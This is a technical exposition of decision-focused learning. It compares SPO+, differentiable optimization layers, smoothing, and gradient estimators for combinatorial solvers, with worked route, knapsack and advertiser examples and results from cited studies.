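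Symmetry is a strong condition for something like travel time, which can run much later than usual but not much earlier. Suppose one route always takes 10 minutes, and the other takes 8 minutes with probability 0.6 and 20 minutes with probability 0.4. The second route averages 12.8 minutes, so the driver should take the first. Let g be the number of minutes by which the model predicts the second route to be slower. The expected SPO+ loss is

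0.6 × max(0, 2 + 2g) + 0.4 × max(0, 10 − 2g).

The expected SPO+ loss reaches its minimum of 4.8 at g = −1, which predicts that the second route is a minute faster. A driver who follows this prediction loses 2.8 minutes on average. Adding a little normally distributed noise to each outcome makes the distribution continuous but doesn't change which route is chosen, so the failure comes from the distribution's lack of symmetry.

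This happens because the subgradient depends only on which decisions are best, not on how much better they are. A day when the second route saves 2 minutes moves the prediction as much as a day when it wastes 10, and days of the first kind are more common. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan proved in general that, for a one-dimensional decision, minimizing SPO+ gives a prediction with the same sign as the median cost, while the best decision depends on the sign of the mean.

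They also found that SPO+ can fail when there are three or more options. Suppose exactly one of three roads is clear each day, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and a blocked road costs 1. Because no road is clear more than half the time, expected SPO+ loss is lowest when the model predicts the same cost for all three. The solver then has no basis for choosing the first road, even though it is the most likely to be clear.

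Squared error handles both cases correctly because its minimizer is the conditional mean for any distribution with finite variance, and the solver needs only that mean here. Squared error is therefore consistent under weaker conditions than SPO+, so consistency alone gives no reason to prefer SPO+. Elmachtoub and Grigas similarly say that neither loss can be called better in advance, and they use experiments, including one on routes through a grid, to argue for SPO+. The consistency theorem doesn't cover models too simple to represent the conditional mean, where SPO+ is most likely to help.

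### From training data to new decisions

With limited data, a model may make good decisions on past examples and poor ones on new examples. El Balghiti and colleagues bounded this difference for the decision loss itself. When S has flat sides, their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every model in the class at once:

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2ω√(2N log(nK²)/n) + ω√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

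Here n is the number of examples, K is the number of corners of S, and ω is the largest possible difference in cost between the best and worst decisions. N is the Natarajan dimension, which measures how many different patterns of decisions the model class can produce. For a linear model, N is at most the number of features times the number of predicted costs. The bound covers every model in the class, so it applies whether the model was trained with SPO+, squared error or anything else.

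The number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so it is important that only its logarithm appears in the bound. The bound is still loose in practice. For a five-by-five grid of junctions with 40 road segments, 70 possible routes and five features, the middle term is about five times ω with 1,000 examples, even though no loss can exceed ω. Bringing that term below ω takes about 30,000 examples, and bringing it down to a tenth of ω takes almost 4 million. The bound is more useful for showing how the need for data grows than for deciding how much to collect.

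El Balghiti and colleagues proved a better bound for strongly convex feasible sets, whose boundaries curve everywhere, like a ball. On such a set, the best decision changes smoothly with the prediction except near a predicted cost vector of zero, so a long predicted vector gives a stable decision. Their margin version of the loss adds a penalty when the predicted vector is shorter than a threshold γ. For suitably restricted linear models, the bound then depends on the number of features and costs only through a logarithm. A larger γ reduces the part of the bound that depends on the model class, but penalizes more predictions.

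These bounds apply to a trained model's decision loss, but they don't show that a low SPO+ loss leads to a low decision loss. For that, researchers use calibration, which specifies how close a model's surrogate loss must be to the lowest possible to guarantee that its decision loss is within ε of the lowest possible. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan proved that, for convex surrogates under mild technical conditions, calibration for a given distribution is equivalent to Fisher consistency. Getting a rate requires uniform calibration, in which one guarantee covers a whole family of distributions.

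For squared error they found a simple one:

excess decision loss ≤ (diameter of S) × √(excess squared error).

"Excess" means the amount above the lowest value that any model could reach. For two routes, if the excess squared error is 0.01, the excess decision loss is at most 0.14. The result holds for any distribution with finite variance, even if training uses no information about the optimization problem.

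Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, showed that a continuous, symmetric cost distribution is not enough to guarantee that a low excess SPO+ loss means a low excess decision loss. In one of their examples, the costs cluster around (9, 0) and (−7, 0), with a mean of (1, 0). Predicting (0, 1) gives an excess decision loss of 1. But as the clusters tighten, the excess SPO+ loss of that prediction shrinks to zero, so no fixed threshold on excess SPO+ loss can rule it out.

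They excluded such cases by requiring the density of the costs to be at least a fixed fraction of a normal density centered on the mean. They also assumed that the model class contains the true mean and isn't too rich. The results then depend on the shape of the feasible set:

| Feasible set | Excess SPO+ loss that guarantees excess decision loss below ε | Rate with n examples |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sides | proportional to ε², for small ε | 1/n^(1/4) |
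| Level set of a smooth, strongly convex function | proportional to ε | 1/n^(1/2) |

The second row applies to a different family of distributions. After a suitable rescaling, these look the same in every direction around the mean, and they aren't too spread out relative to the mean. Cutting the guaranteed loss to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data in the first row and 100 times as much in the second.

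The constants can also make the guarantee much weaker. For flat-sided feasible sets, it includes a factor that shrinks exponentially as the number of costs grows and is smaller for long, thin sets. For a unit cube in ten dimensions, this factor is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Liu and Grigas left open whether the rate of 1/n^(1/4) can be improved. Hu and colleagues had already proved a rate at least as fast as 1/n^(1/2) for squared error on flat-sided sets. Both rates are upper bounds, so they don't prove that SPO+ learns more slowly, but current guarantees are stronger for squared error when the model class is correct.

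SPO+ can also give a probabilistic bound on the loss of a single new decision, without assumptions about symmetry or the model class. *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (2026) computes a trained model's SPO+ loss on held-out examples and sets a threshold that, say, 90% of them fall below, with a small correction for sample size. If new cases resemble the held-out ones, the next SPO+ loss is below the threshold with probability at least 90%. The same guarantee holds for the decision loss, because it is never larger than the SPO+ loss.

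The decision loss would give a tighter threshold but would work poorly for choosing a more cautious decision. The set of cost vectors with a decision loss below the threshold includes arbitrarily large ones for which the planned decision is still the best, so every alternative has unlimited worst-case regret. SPO+ rises when the true gap is much larger than the predicted one, as it did for the flat line in traffic grade 3, so a threshold on SPO+ limits how large those cost vectors can be.

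### When one training step improves decisions

Consistency and calibration apply to models close to the minimum of the surrogate. Shen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Updates Improve Decisions?*, studied a single training step from any starting point. The theory covers surrogates in general, and its main examples are reinforcement learning and language models.

Let G be the gradient of the expected surrogate loss and H the gradient of the expected decision loss, both with respect to the trainable parameters. For a small step, the improvement in decisions depends on the angle between the step and H. Shen bounds the difference between this improvement and a fixed multiple k of the improvement in the surrogate. The first term of the bound is proportional to the step size and to the length of H − kG, which measures how much the gradients differ in direction. The second is proportional to the square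 of the step size and comes from the curvature of the two losses. These errors add up over many steps, so decisions are certain to improve only if k times the surrogate's total improvement exceeds their sum.

Shen also proved that every small step that reduces the surrogate also reduces the decision loss if and only if G and H point in the same direction. This condition is demanding, but a particular step can reduce the decision loss without it. Training more parameters makes better decisions possible, but it can also add directions in which the surrogate falls while the decision loss rises.

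In the skewed route example, training on the SPO+ loss can make decisions worse. The model initially predicts that the second route is a minute slower, so the driver correctly takes the first, and the expected SPO+ loss is 5.6. Training steadily lowers the loss to 4.8 by reducing the predicted gap, which passes zero along the way. The driver then switches to the second route, and the average trip goes from 10 minutes to 12.8.

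Shen's bounds assume that the decision loss is smooth, but it isn't smooth in this example or in any single context with a flat-sided feasible set. The assumption is more reasonable when the loss is averaged over many varied contexts, or when a policy chooses actions at random with probabilities that change gradually. In Shen's language-model experiments, the cosine between the two gradients was 0.074 before any deliberate corruption, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Corruption lowered it to −0.605, and in all five runs Shen then found directions that improved the surrogate while making decisions worse.

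SPO+ also needs the full vector of true costs, but a driver usually learns only how long the chosen route took. *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (2026) replaces c in the subgradient with a cost estimate computed from the features, and proves that training converges for any surrogate whose subgradients meet certain regularity bounds. If the estimate is close to the conditional mean, this substitution also corrects the error in the skewed example. With 12.8 minutes as the target for the second route, SPO+ is zero only when the model predicts that route to be at least 1.4 minutes slower. But an estimate that good could also go straight to the solver, so the extra training helps mainly when the final model has to be simpler than the one that produced the estimate.

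## How can a model be trained through a continuous optimization problem?

Training with SPO+ only requires the solver to return decisions. When the best decision changes smoothly with the prediction, a program can instead differentiate the solver's decision with respect to the prediction and train the model directly on the true cost. *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (Donti, Amos and Kolter, 2017) did this for problems where the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost under a predicted distribution.

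Write θ for the model's weights, ŷ for its prediction, z for the decision and L for the true cost of that decision. The chain rule gives

dL/dθ = (dL/dz) · (dz/dŷ) · (dŷ/dθ).

The first factor comes from the known cost formula and the observed outcome, and the last comes from ordinary backpropagation. The middle factor, which measures how the best decision changes with the prediction, is harder to compute. A solver finds the best decision by iteration, so there is usually no formula to differentiate.

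One option is to differentiate every step the solver takes, which Sadana and colleagues call "unrolling". In *OptNet*, Amos and Kolter (2017) point out that this makes the network much larger and is difficult when the problem has constraints. They use implicit differentiation instead, which needs only the equations that the final answer satisfies.

### Differentiating the optimality conditions

Take a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

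minimize ½ zᵀQz + qᵀz subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h.

Suppose the prediction determines q. At the best decision, each constraint has a multiplier, which measures how much the objective would improve if that constraint loosened slightly. With multipliers ν for the equalities and λ ≥ 0 for the inequalities, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for an optimum include

Qz + q + Aᵀν + Gᵀλ = 0,

Az = b,

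λᵢ(Gz − h)ᵢ = 0 for every inequality i.

The last line means that an inequality either holds with equality, which makes it active, or has a multiplier of zero. If q changes by a small amount dq, the new solution must satisfy the same equations, so the changes in z, λ and ν must satisfy

Q dz + Gᵀdλ + Aᵀdν = −dq,

λᵢ(G dz)ᵢ + (Gz − h)ᵢ dλᵢ = 0 for every i,

A dz = 0.

These equations are linear in the unknown changes, so solving one linear system gives dz. For training, a single solve with the transposed matrix, using dL/dz on the right-hand side, gives the gradient of the loss with respect to q without computing the full table of derivatives. The same solve also gives the gradients with respect to Q, A, b, G and h, so a model can learn to predict those too.

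### A limit that blocks the gradient

Return to the advertiser who reaches u customers, each worth an uncertain revenue y. Suppose reaching them costs ½u², and the advertiser can reach at most 3. The program minimizes ½u² − ŷu subject to u ≤ 3, and its KKT conditions are

u − ŷ + λ = 0 and λ(u − 3) = 0.

Writing u′ and λ′ for the derivatives with respect to ŷ, differentiation gives

u′ + λ′ = 1 and λu′ + (u − 3)λ′ = 0.

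If ŷ is 2, the advertiser reaches 2 customers and the limit is inactive, so λ = 0. The second equation then gives λ′ = 0, and the first gives u′ = 1. If ŷ is 5, the limit holds the decision at 3 and λ = 2. The second equation then gives u′ = 0, which means that a slightly different prediction would lead to the same decision.

Suppose the true revenue is 1, so the best decision is to reach one customer. The decision loss is ½(u − 1)², and its gradient with respect to the prediction is (u − 1)u′.

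| Prediction | Decision | Multiplier | u′ | Decision loss | Training gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | undefined | 2 | undefined |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The prediction of 5 is the worst of the three, but it gets no correction. If the true revenue were 6, the best decision would be 3 and a zero gradient would be right. The gradient is zero in both cases, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart. At exactly 3, the slope is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, and the linear system has no unique solution.

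Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt (2023), in *You Shall Pass*, proved a general version of this for convex problems. When every active constraint has a positive multiplier, a small change in the prediction leaves all of them active, so the decision can only move along them. If only moving the decision directly off those constraints would improve the true objective, the training gradient is zero even though the decision is wrong. Each additional independent active constraint removes another direction in which the decision can move.

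They proposed choosing the feasible point closest to the model's output, whatever the true objective is. To compute the gradient, they treat the feasible set as a ball touching that point, which removes the gradient in only one direction. A penalty on the distance between the output and the decision provides a gradient in that direction. For the advertiser, this penalty would pull the 5 back toward 3, the edge of the region with useful gradients.

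In a portfolio test with a nonquadratic objective, differentiating the true problem gave a normalized regret of 0.834 and took 7,965 seconds. Choosing the closest point instead reduced regret to 0.506 and time to 762 seconds. Adding the ball and penalty lowered regret further, to 0.438, but took 801 seconds. Most of the improvement therefore came from the simpler objective. Donti and colleagues suggest another safeguard, training on a weighted mix of the true cost and the likelihood of the data. The likelihood term can still correct a prediction when the decision can't change.

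### Optimization as a network layer

OptNet uses a quadratic program as a layer in a neural network, with the program's solution as the layer's output. If the objective's quadratic matrix Q is positive definite and the equality constraints are independent, the solution is differentiable at almost every input. To find the solution, Amos and Kolter's solver factorizes nearly the same matrix that the gradient requires, so it can reuse the factors. Factorizing takes time proportional to the cube of the problem's size, but reusing the factors takes time proportional only to the square, so computing the gradient adds little time once the program is solved.

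The forward solve still takes a lot of computation. Amos and Kolter ran many small problems in parallel on a graphics processor and solved 128 of them, each with 100 variables and 100 inequalities, in 0.18 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi. In 2017, they put the practical limit at just under 1,000 variables.

OptNet users had to put their problem into the standard quadratic form by hand. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) removed that step with cvxpylayers, software that accepts a convex problem written much as it would appear on paper. The software translates the problem into a cone program, a standard form that covers every convex problem, then solves it, differentiates the solution and translates the result back. Storing the translation as a sparse matrix cut translation time from 18.9 to 1.5 milliseconds in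 one example.

The cvxpylayers software was about as fast as OptNet's solver on dense quadratic programs with 128 variables. It was roughly five times faster on programs with 1,024 variables and mostly zero coefficients, because OptNet's solver can't take advantage of the zeros. The method assumes the problem has a unique solution. Where the derivative doesn't exist, the software substitutes a least-squares solution to the linear system so that training can continue. For the advertiser's system at a prediction of 3, the smallest such solution is a slope of ½, halfway between the two one-sided slopes.

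### Inventory, generators and a battery

Donti and colleagues tested task-based learning on three problems. The first was a simulated newsvendor problem, with both linear and quadratic costs and demand that depends on observed features. They compared models trained to maximize likelihood, models trained on the task, and networks that map features directly to an order. Each comparison covered ten sets of true parameters, with 1,000 test cases per set.

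When the true relationship was linear, a linear model trained to maximize likelihood did best. A nonlinear model trained the same way could also represent the relationship, but it needed more data and did worse than the models trained on the task. When the true relationship was nonlinear, the linear model trained to maximize likelihood did very badly. A linear model trained on the task was just as misspecified but did much better, and a nonlinear model trained on the task did best.

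The second problem used data from a real electrical grid, with seven years for training and the following 1.75 years for testing. An operator has to schedule generation for each of the next 24 hours, with a limit on how much output can change from one hour to the next. The objective penalized each unit of shortage by 50 and each unit of excess by 0.5, and added a quadratic penalty for any mismatch. A neural network predicted average demand, and the scheduler assumed normally distributed errors with constant variance. Donti and colleagues knew this assumption was false but kept it because it is common and makes the problem easy to solve.

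Over ten runs, the task-based network's cost was 38.6% lower than that of the same network trained on squared error, although its forecasts were less accurate. Its cost was 8.6% lower than that of a network trained on squared error with extra weight on costly examples. These figures imply that reweighting alone cut the cost by about 33%, so much of the gain did not require differentiating through the solver. But the reweighted network's results varied widely between runs, and reweighting only works when each hour has a separate cost.

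The lopsided penalties also contribute to the large gain. Without the quadratic term and the limit on changes, the optimal schedule would cover the 99th percentile of demand, where a wrong assumption about the shape of the errors matters most. The optimizer always enforces the limit on changes, which a network that chose schedules directly could not learn to obey.

In the third problem, a battery buys and sells electricity over 24 hours using predicted prices. The objective combines trading profit with quadratic penalties for deviating from half charge and for charging or discharging quickly. Donti and colleagues trained on about five years of prices and tested on one. The table shows mean costs and standard deviations over ten runs. Lower is better, and a negative cost is a net gain.

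| Weights on half charge and slow charging | Squared-error network | Task-based network | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.05 | −1.45 ± 4.67 | −2.92 ± 0.30 | 102% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 4.96 ± 4.85 | 2.28 ± 2.99 | 54% |
| 10 and 5 | 131 ± 145 | 95.9 ± 29.8 | 27% |
| 35 and 15 | 173 ± 7.38 | 170 ± 2.16 | 2% |

None of these improvements is statistically significant, and the 102% is large partly because the baseline is close to zero. But the task-based network's results varied less between runs in every row. Donti and colleagues attribute this to hedging against price spikes.

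### Smoothing a linear program

The battery's quadratic penalties also make its best schedule change smoothly with predicted prices. Without that curvature, as in a purely linear objective, the active constraints keep the best schedule at a corner of the feasible region when prices change slightly, so its derivative with respect to prices is zero. The derivative is undefined at prices where corners tie.

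Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, restored the curvature by adding a small quadratic term, γ times the squared length of the decision vector. Suppose the driver from the earlier sections can split a trip between two routes, and the model predicts that the second takes d minutes longer. The smoothed problem puts a share

w = ½ − d/(4γ)

of the trip on the second route, cut off at 0 and 1. The share changes with the prediction only when the two predicted times are within 2γ minutes of each other.

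In traffic grade 1, the least-squares line predicted that the second route would be 0.9 minutes slower, but it was 1 minute faster. With γ = 1, the driver puts 27.5% of the trip on the second route, and each extra predicted minute lowers that share by 25 percentage points. The training gradient is therefore 0.25, and a gradient descent step correctly lowers the route's predicted time. With γ = 0.1, the smoothing applies only when the predicted times are within 0.2 minutes of each other, so the gradient is zero.

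Smoothing also changes the problem. With γ = 1, the split trip takes 0.25 minutes longer than the better route according to the predicted times. Wilder and colleagues proved that this extra time is never more than γ times the squared diameter of the feasible set, a bound of 2 minutes here. Smoothing shifts the training target too, because the smoothed loss keeps falling until the model predicts that the second route is 2 minutes faster, although any predicted advantage would lead to the right choice. Wilder and colleagues remove the quadratic term after training, so the final decisions come from the original problem.

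*Interior Point Solving for LP-based prediction+optimisation* (Mandi and Guns, 2020) uses a logarithmic barrier instead. It subtracts λ times the sum of the logarithms of the decision variables from the objective, where λ is now the strength of the smoothing. The barrier becomes infinite as any variable approaches zero, so the decision never reaches a corner. Many linear-programming solvers already use this barrier and reduce λ step by step, and Mandi and Guns stop that reduction early. The table applies both kinds of smoothing to the two routes, with γ and λ equal to 1.

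| Predicted extra minutes | Share on second route, quadratic | Change per extra minute | Share on second route, barrier | Change per extra minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.275 | −0.25 | 0.393 | −0.109 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.232 | −0.049 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | −0.008 |

The barrier's gradient never reaches zero, but it shrinks as the predicted gap grows, roughly in proportion to one over the gap squared. The barrier also moves the decision further from the corner.

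Wilder and colleagues tested quadratic smoothing on a task that involves predicting which scientific papers cite each other from the words they contain, and then matching papers in pairs. A two-layer network found 6.15 correct matches on average when trained through the smoothed problem, compared with 3.49 when trained on classification error. A one-layer network did worse when trained through the smoothed problem (2.50) than on classification error (2.99), and random decisions scored 2.45.

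Mandi and Guns scheduled jobs on machines using predicted Irish electricity prices. Their barrier method had an average regret of 10,774, compared with 11,073 for SPO+, 13,322 for two-stage training and 13,652 for quadratic smoothing. The gap to SPO+ is small next to the barrier method's standard deviation of 1,715. Changing the amount of smoothing had a larger effect. Lowering the λ cutoff from 0.1 to 0.001 raised the barrier method's regret to 14,620, and lowering it to 10⁻¹⁰ raised the regret to 21,594, partly because of numerical problems. One pass through the training data could take 15 minutes.

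### Keeping a gradient far from the boundary

*Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) showed how hard it is to choose the amount of quadratic smoothing. In simulations of picking the most valuable of up to 100 items, a smoothing weight below 1 left the decision essentially unchanged, and the gradient of the decision loss was zero. A weight of 5 moved the decision by 1.17, where switching completely to another item counts as 2.

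The proposed solution is to keep the smoothed solver but train on a surrogate loss, such as SPO+ or a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss is the decision loss plus the amount by which the chosen decision's predicted cost falls below that of the truly best decision. Its gradient includes the difference between these two decisions, which doesn't vanish when the chosen decision stops changing with the predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that the second route is 3 minutes slower, the decision loss has no gradient under quadratic smoothing with γ = 1, but training on the contrastive loss still lowers that route's predicted time. In tests on shortest paths, knapsack problems and warehouse location, training on either surrogate consistently gave lower regret than training on the decision loss through the same solver.

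Mandi and colleagues also replaced the exact solver with DYS-Net, a faster approximate layer. Finding the closest point that satisfies all the constraints of a linear program is slow, but finding the closest point that satisfies only the equalities, or only the requirement that no variable is negative, is easy. DYS-Net combines these two operations repeatedly until the answer stops changing, and it approximates the gradient without solving a linear system. On large shortest-path problems, DYS-Net with the contrastive loss took a third of the training time of SPO+, with slightly higher regret. On the largest warehouse problems, it had the lowest regret and the shortest training time of the decision-focused methods they compared.

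## How can a model be trained when the solver's output jumps?

Suppose a hiker can carry 5 kilograms and wants the most valuable load. One item weighs 5 kilograms and has a predicted value of 10. Two others weigh 3 and 2 kilograms, with predicted values of 6 and 3.9. The solver packs the 5-kilogram item because the other two are worth only 9.9 together. Raising the last prediction from 3.9 to 3.95 leaves the load unchanged, but raising it to 4.1 replaces the whole load. As with shortest paths, the derivative of the decision with respect to the predictions is therefore either zero or undefined.

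The smoothing methods from the previous section can help with linear programs, but smoothing a knapsack problem so that it allows half an item changes the problem. Even in a linear program, more smoothing moves the decision further from the exact one. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) could bound this distance only by assuming that the best and second-best decisions are rarely close in predicted cost.

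Other methods keep the exact solver and either replace its missing derivative or train on a loss that doesn't need one.

### Interpolating between two solver calls

Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, run the solver a second time on altered costs. Let L be the loss from the decision w, and dL/dw its gradient with respect to that decision. Each training step has three parts:

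1. Solve with the predicted costs ĉ to get w(ĉ).
2. Solve again with the costs ĉ + λ(dL/dw) to get a second decision, w′.
3. Use (w′ − w(ĉ))/λ as the gradient with respect to ĉ.

The second call raises the cost of whatever increased the loss, and λ controls by how much.

In the SPO+ example, the two routes have true costs (4, 5) and predicted costs (5, 4.5), so the driver wrongly takes the second. If the loss is the true cost of the trip, dL/dw is (4, 5). With λ = 1, the second call to the solver uses the costs (9, 9.5) and returns the first route. The gradient is (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), and a step of size 0.5 against it changes the prediction to (4.5, 5), for which the solver correctly returns the first route. With λ = 0.3, the altered costs are (6.2, 6), so the solver returns the second route again and the gradient is zero. In this example, the second call returns a different route only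 if λ is above 0.5.

Vlastelica and colleagues suggest setting λ near the average predicted cost divided by the average size of dL/dw. They used values of about 10 to 20 and found that the exact choice mattered little. They also proved that the update is the true gradient of a continuous function that is made of flat and sloping pieces and bridges the jumps in the original loss.

When the loss is the true cost of the decision, this function has a simple formula. If z(ĉ) is the lowest predicted cost of any decision, the function is

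[z(ĉ + λc) − z(ĉ)]/λ.

This is a finite-difference estimate of how fast z changes as the prediction moves in the direction of the true costs. The exact rate of change is c·w(ĉ), the true cost of the chosen decision. Huang and Gupta (2024) used the same relationship in their perturbation-gradient losses, but took the difference backward, from ĉ − hc to ĉ, or centrally, from ĉ − hc to ĉ + hc. Because z is concave, the forward difference never exceeds the decision's true cost, and the backward difference is never below it.

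The table shows each version for the two routes with a step of 1, after subtracting the best possible cost of 4.

| Predicted advantage of the better route | Decision loss | Forward (interpolation) | Backward | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forward version corrects predictions that are slightly wrong and ignores correct ones. The backward version does the opposite, pushing barely correct predictions further from the boundary. The central version does both. All three need two solver calls per example, and none gives a gradient when the prediction is far from the boundary. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) note in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* that the approximation error of Huang and Gupta's loss vanishes as the number of training examples grows.

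Interpolation doesn't require the true costs if the loss can be computed from the decision alone. Vlastelica and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 terrain maps from a video game, with only the shortest path on each map as the label. On test maps, 96.0% of the network's paths had the lowest possible cost on a 12-by-12 grid, and 94.0% on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard image network without a solver scored 23.0% and 0.0%. These results are strong evidence for putting a solver inside the model, but they don't show how interpolation compares with other ways of training through one.

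### Averaging over random costs

Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, add random noise to the predicted costs and average the solver's decisions:

w_ε(ĉ) = E[w(ĉ + εZ)],

where Z is the noise and ε its strength. The average changes smoothly because a small change in ĉ slightly changes how often each decision wins. For standard normal noise, its derivative is E[w(ĉ + εZ)Zᵀ]/ε. A program estimates this from M random draws, each requiring one solver call, and it can run the calls in parallel.

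For the prediction (5, 4.5), the strength of the noise has a large effect.

| Noise strength ε | Chance of choosing the second route | Size of the gradient for each route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 63.8% | 0.265 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 0.028 |

The decision almost never changes when there is too little noise, and it hardly depends on the prediction when there is too much. In an image-classification test, Berthet and colleagues found that very low and very high noise hurt accuracy, but a wide range in between worked well. The estimated gradient is unbiased for the smoothed problem, but with any fixed amount of noise, that problem differs from the original.

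They also give a convex loss, the Fenchel-Young loss, that avoids the derivative. Its gradient with respect to ĉ is w(c) − w_ε(ĉ), or (0.638, −0.638) in this example with ε = 1. Training needs only one noisy solver call per example, and the data need only include the best past decisions.

However, those decisions don't show how much better they were than the alternatives. In the earlier skewed example, the second route is faster 60% of the time but slower on average. The Fenchel-Young loss is lowest when the solver picks that route in 60% of the noisy draws, so the driver would wrongly choose it, as with SPO+.

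Niepert, Minervini and Franceschi (2021), in *Implicit MLE*, combine random noise with interpolation. Their method adds noise to the costs and solves, then shifts the noisy costs by λ(dL/dw) and solves again. At λ = 0.3, where plain interpolation gave no gradient, standard normal noise produces a nonzero gradient in about 8% of draws. The average gradient over all draws is 0.27, close to the exact value of 0.265. At λ = 5, about 64% of draws give a nonzero gradient, but the average falls to 0.13. *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) adjusts λ during training to balance how often the gradient is nonzero against how biased it is.

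### Leaving the solver out of the backward pass

Sahoo, Paulus and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms*, solve once to get the decision w, then use −dL/dw as the gradient with respect to the predicted costs ĉ. The sign is negative because raising an option's predicted cost makes the solver use it less. They prove that repeated small steps of this kind, applied directly to the costs, eventually reach a decision with a lower loss under a linear approximation, if one exists.

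For the two routes, −dL/dw is (−4, −5), so a training step raises both predicted costs. Most of that increase is the same for both routes and doesn't affect the decision, because the driver always takes exactly one route. Subtracting the average leaves (0.5, −0.5), and a step of size 1 against it gives predicted costs of (4.5, 5). Sahoo and colleagues call this subtraction a projection. They also rescale the predicted costs to a fixed length, since doubling every cost leaves the decision unchanged.

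In a task of choosing five words that explain a beer rating, these corrections reduced the test error from 4.75 to 2.62, equal to the error of implicit maximum likelihood. In an image-retrieval task, the method did worse than interpolation even with the corrections.

Another problem arises when the true costs c are known. If L is the true cost of the decision w, dL/dw equals c whatever the solver returns. With both corrections in place, training then maximizes the correlation between predicted and true costs, which measures accuracy. The solver influences training only if dL/dw depends on the decision, as it does when L is the squared distance from the best past decision.

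### Comparing stored decisions

*Contrastive Losses and Solution Caching for Predict-and-Optimize* (Mulamba, Mandi and co-authors, 2021) reduces solver calls by storing decisions. The method calls the solver on only a random fraction of training steps and adds each answer to a cache. On the other steps, it chooses the cached decision with the lowest predicted cost. Caching works with SPO+, the smoothing methods and the contrastive loss from the previous section.

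A cached decision is always feasible, but it may not be the best one under the prediction. If the model makes an unused route look better than it is, training won't correct that error until the solver returns the route and the program stores it. Solving more often reduces this bias but takes more time.

Mandi et al. (2022) trained the model to rank the decisions stored in the cache. A pairwise loss penalizes the model when it puts two decisions in the wrong order, and a listwise loss compares the whole predicted ranking with the true one. Suppose three stored routes actually take 20, 22 and 35 minutes. A ranking loss can use all three comparisons, which gives the model more information than knowing only which route is fastest. But a model with limited capacity may become less accurate at identifying the fastest route as it improves the order of the two slower ones.

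### Learning a loss that imitates the decision loss

Shah and co-authors (2022) made all the solver calls before training. For each training example, their method generates many possible predictions near the true costs, solves the problem for each and records the decision loss. It then fits a simple function to these results, such as squared error with a different weight for each cost. The predictive model trains on the fitted functions, called locally optimized decision losses (LODLs), without calling the solver again.

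How well the model trains then depends on the shape of the fitted function. If two routes have true costs of 4 and 5 and the model predicts the first correctly, a prediction of 3.5 for the second leads to the wrong choice, while a prediction of 6.5 does no harm. A symmetric squared error penalizes both equally. Separate weights for overprediction and underprediction can remove the penalty on 6.5, but the function still penalizes a harmless prediction of 4.5.

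The fitted function may also be wrong far from the predictions used to fit it. In 2024, Shah and co-authors addressed this with efficient global losses (EGL), a method that draws its sample predictions from trained models. EGL also learns one rule that produces a loss from an example's features, so it doesn't have to fit a separate loss for each example.

Kotary, Di Vito and colleagues, in *Learning Joint Models of Prediction and Optimization*, found a similar problem when they replaced the solver with a neural network. The network was accurate on costs like those in its training data, but as the predictive model learned, its outputs drifted outside that range, where regret rose quickly. They solved this by training one network to go straight from features to decisions, though they tested it only on continuous problems.

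### Training with few solver calls

The table gives the number of solver calls needed to train on 1,000 examples for 100 passes.

| Method | Solver calls |
|---|---|
| Random perturbation, 10 draws | 1,000,000 |
| Learned loss, 500 sample predictions per example | 500,000, all before training |
| Interpolation | 200,000 |
| SPO+ | 101,000 |
| Identity method | 100,000 |
| SPO+ with a cache, solving 5% of the time | about 6,000 |
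| Dual-guided loss, updated every 20 passes | 5,000 |
| Solver-free loss | 1,000, all before training |

The solver-free loss in the last row, from Berden and co-authors (2025), uses the fact that a corner of a linear program is optimal if no neighboring corner has a lower cost. Before training, their method finds the best corner for each example and that corner's neighbors. The loss then checks whether the model predicts a lower cost for any neighbor than for the best corner. It has to require some margin, because otherwise the model could satisfy every comparison by predicting zero for every cost. In their experiments, the method greatly reduced computation with little decline in decision quality. The table leaves out the work of finding the neighbors, and some corners have a great many.

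*A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson, 2025) instead uses the multipliers that the solver returns along with its solution. The method applies to problems where the solver must choose exactly one option from each group, subject to limits shared across groups. In a knapsack, each item is a group with two options, "take" and "leave", and the multiplier on the shared limit measures the value of extra capacity.

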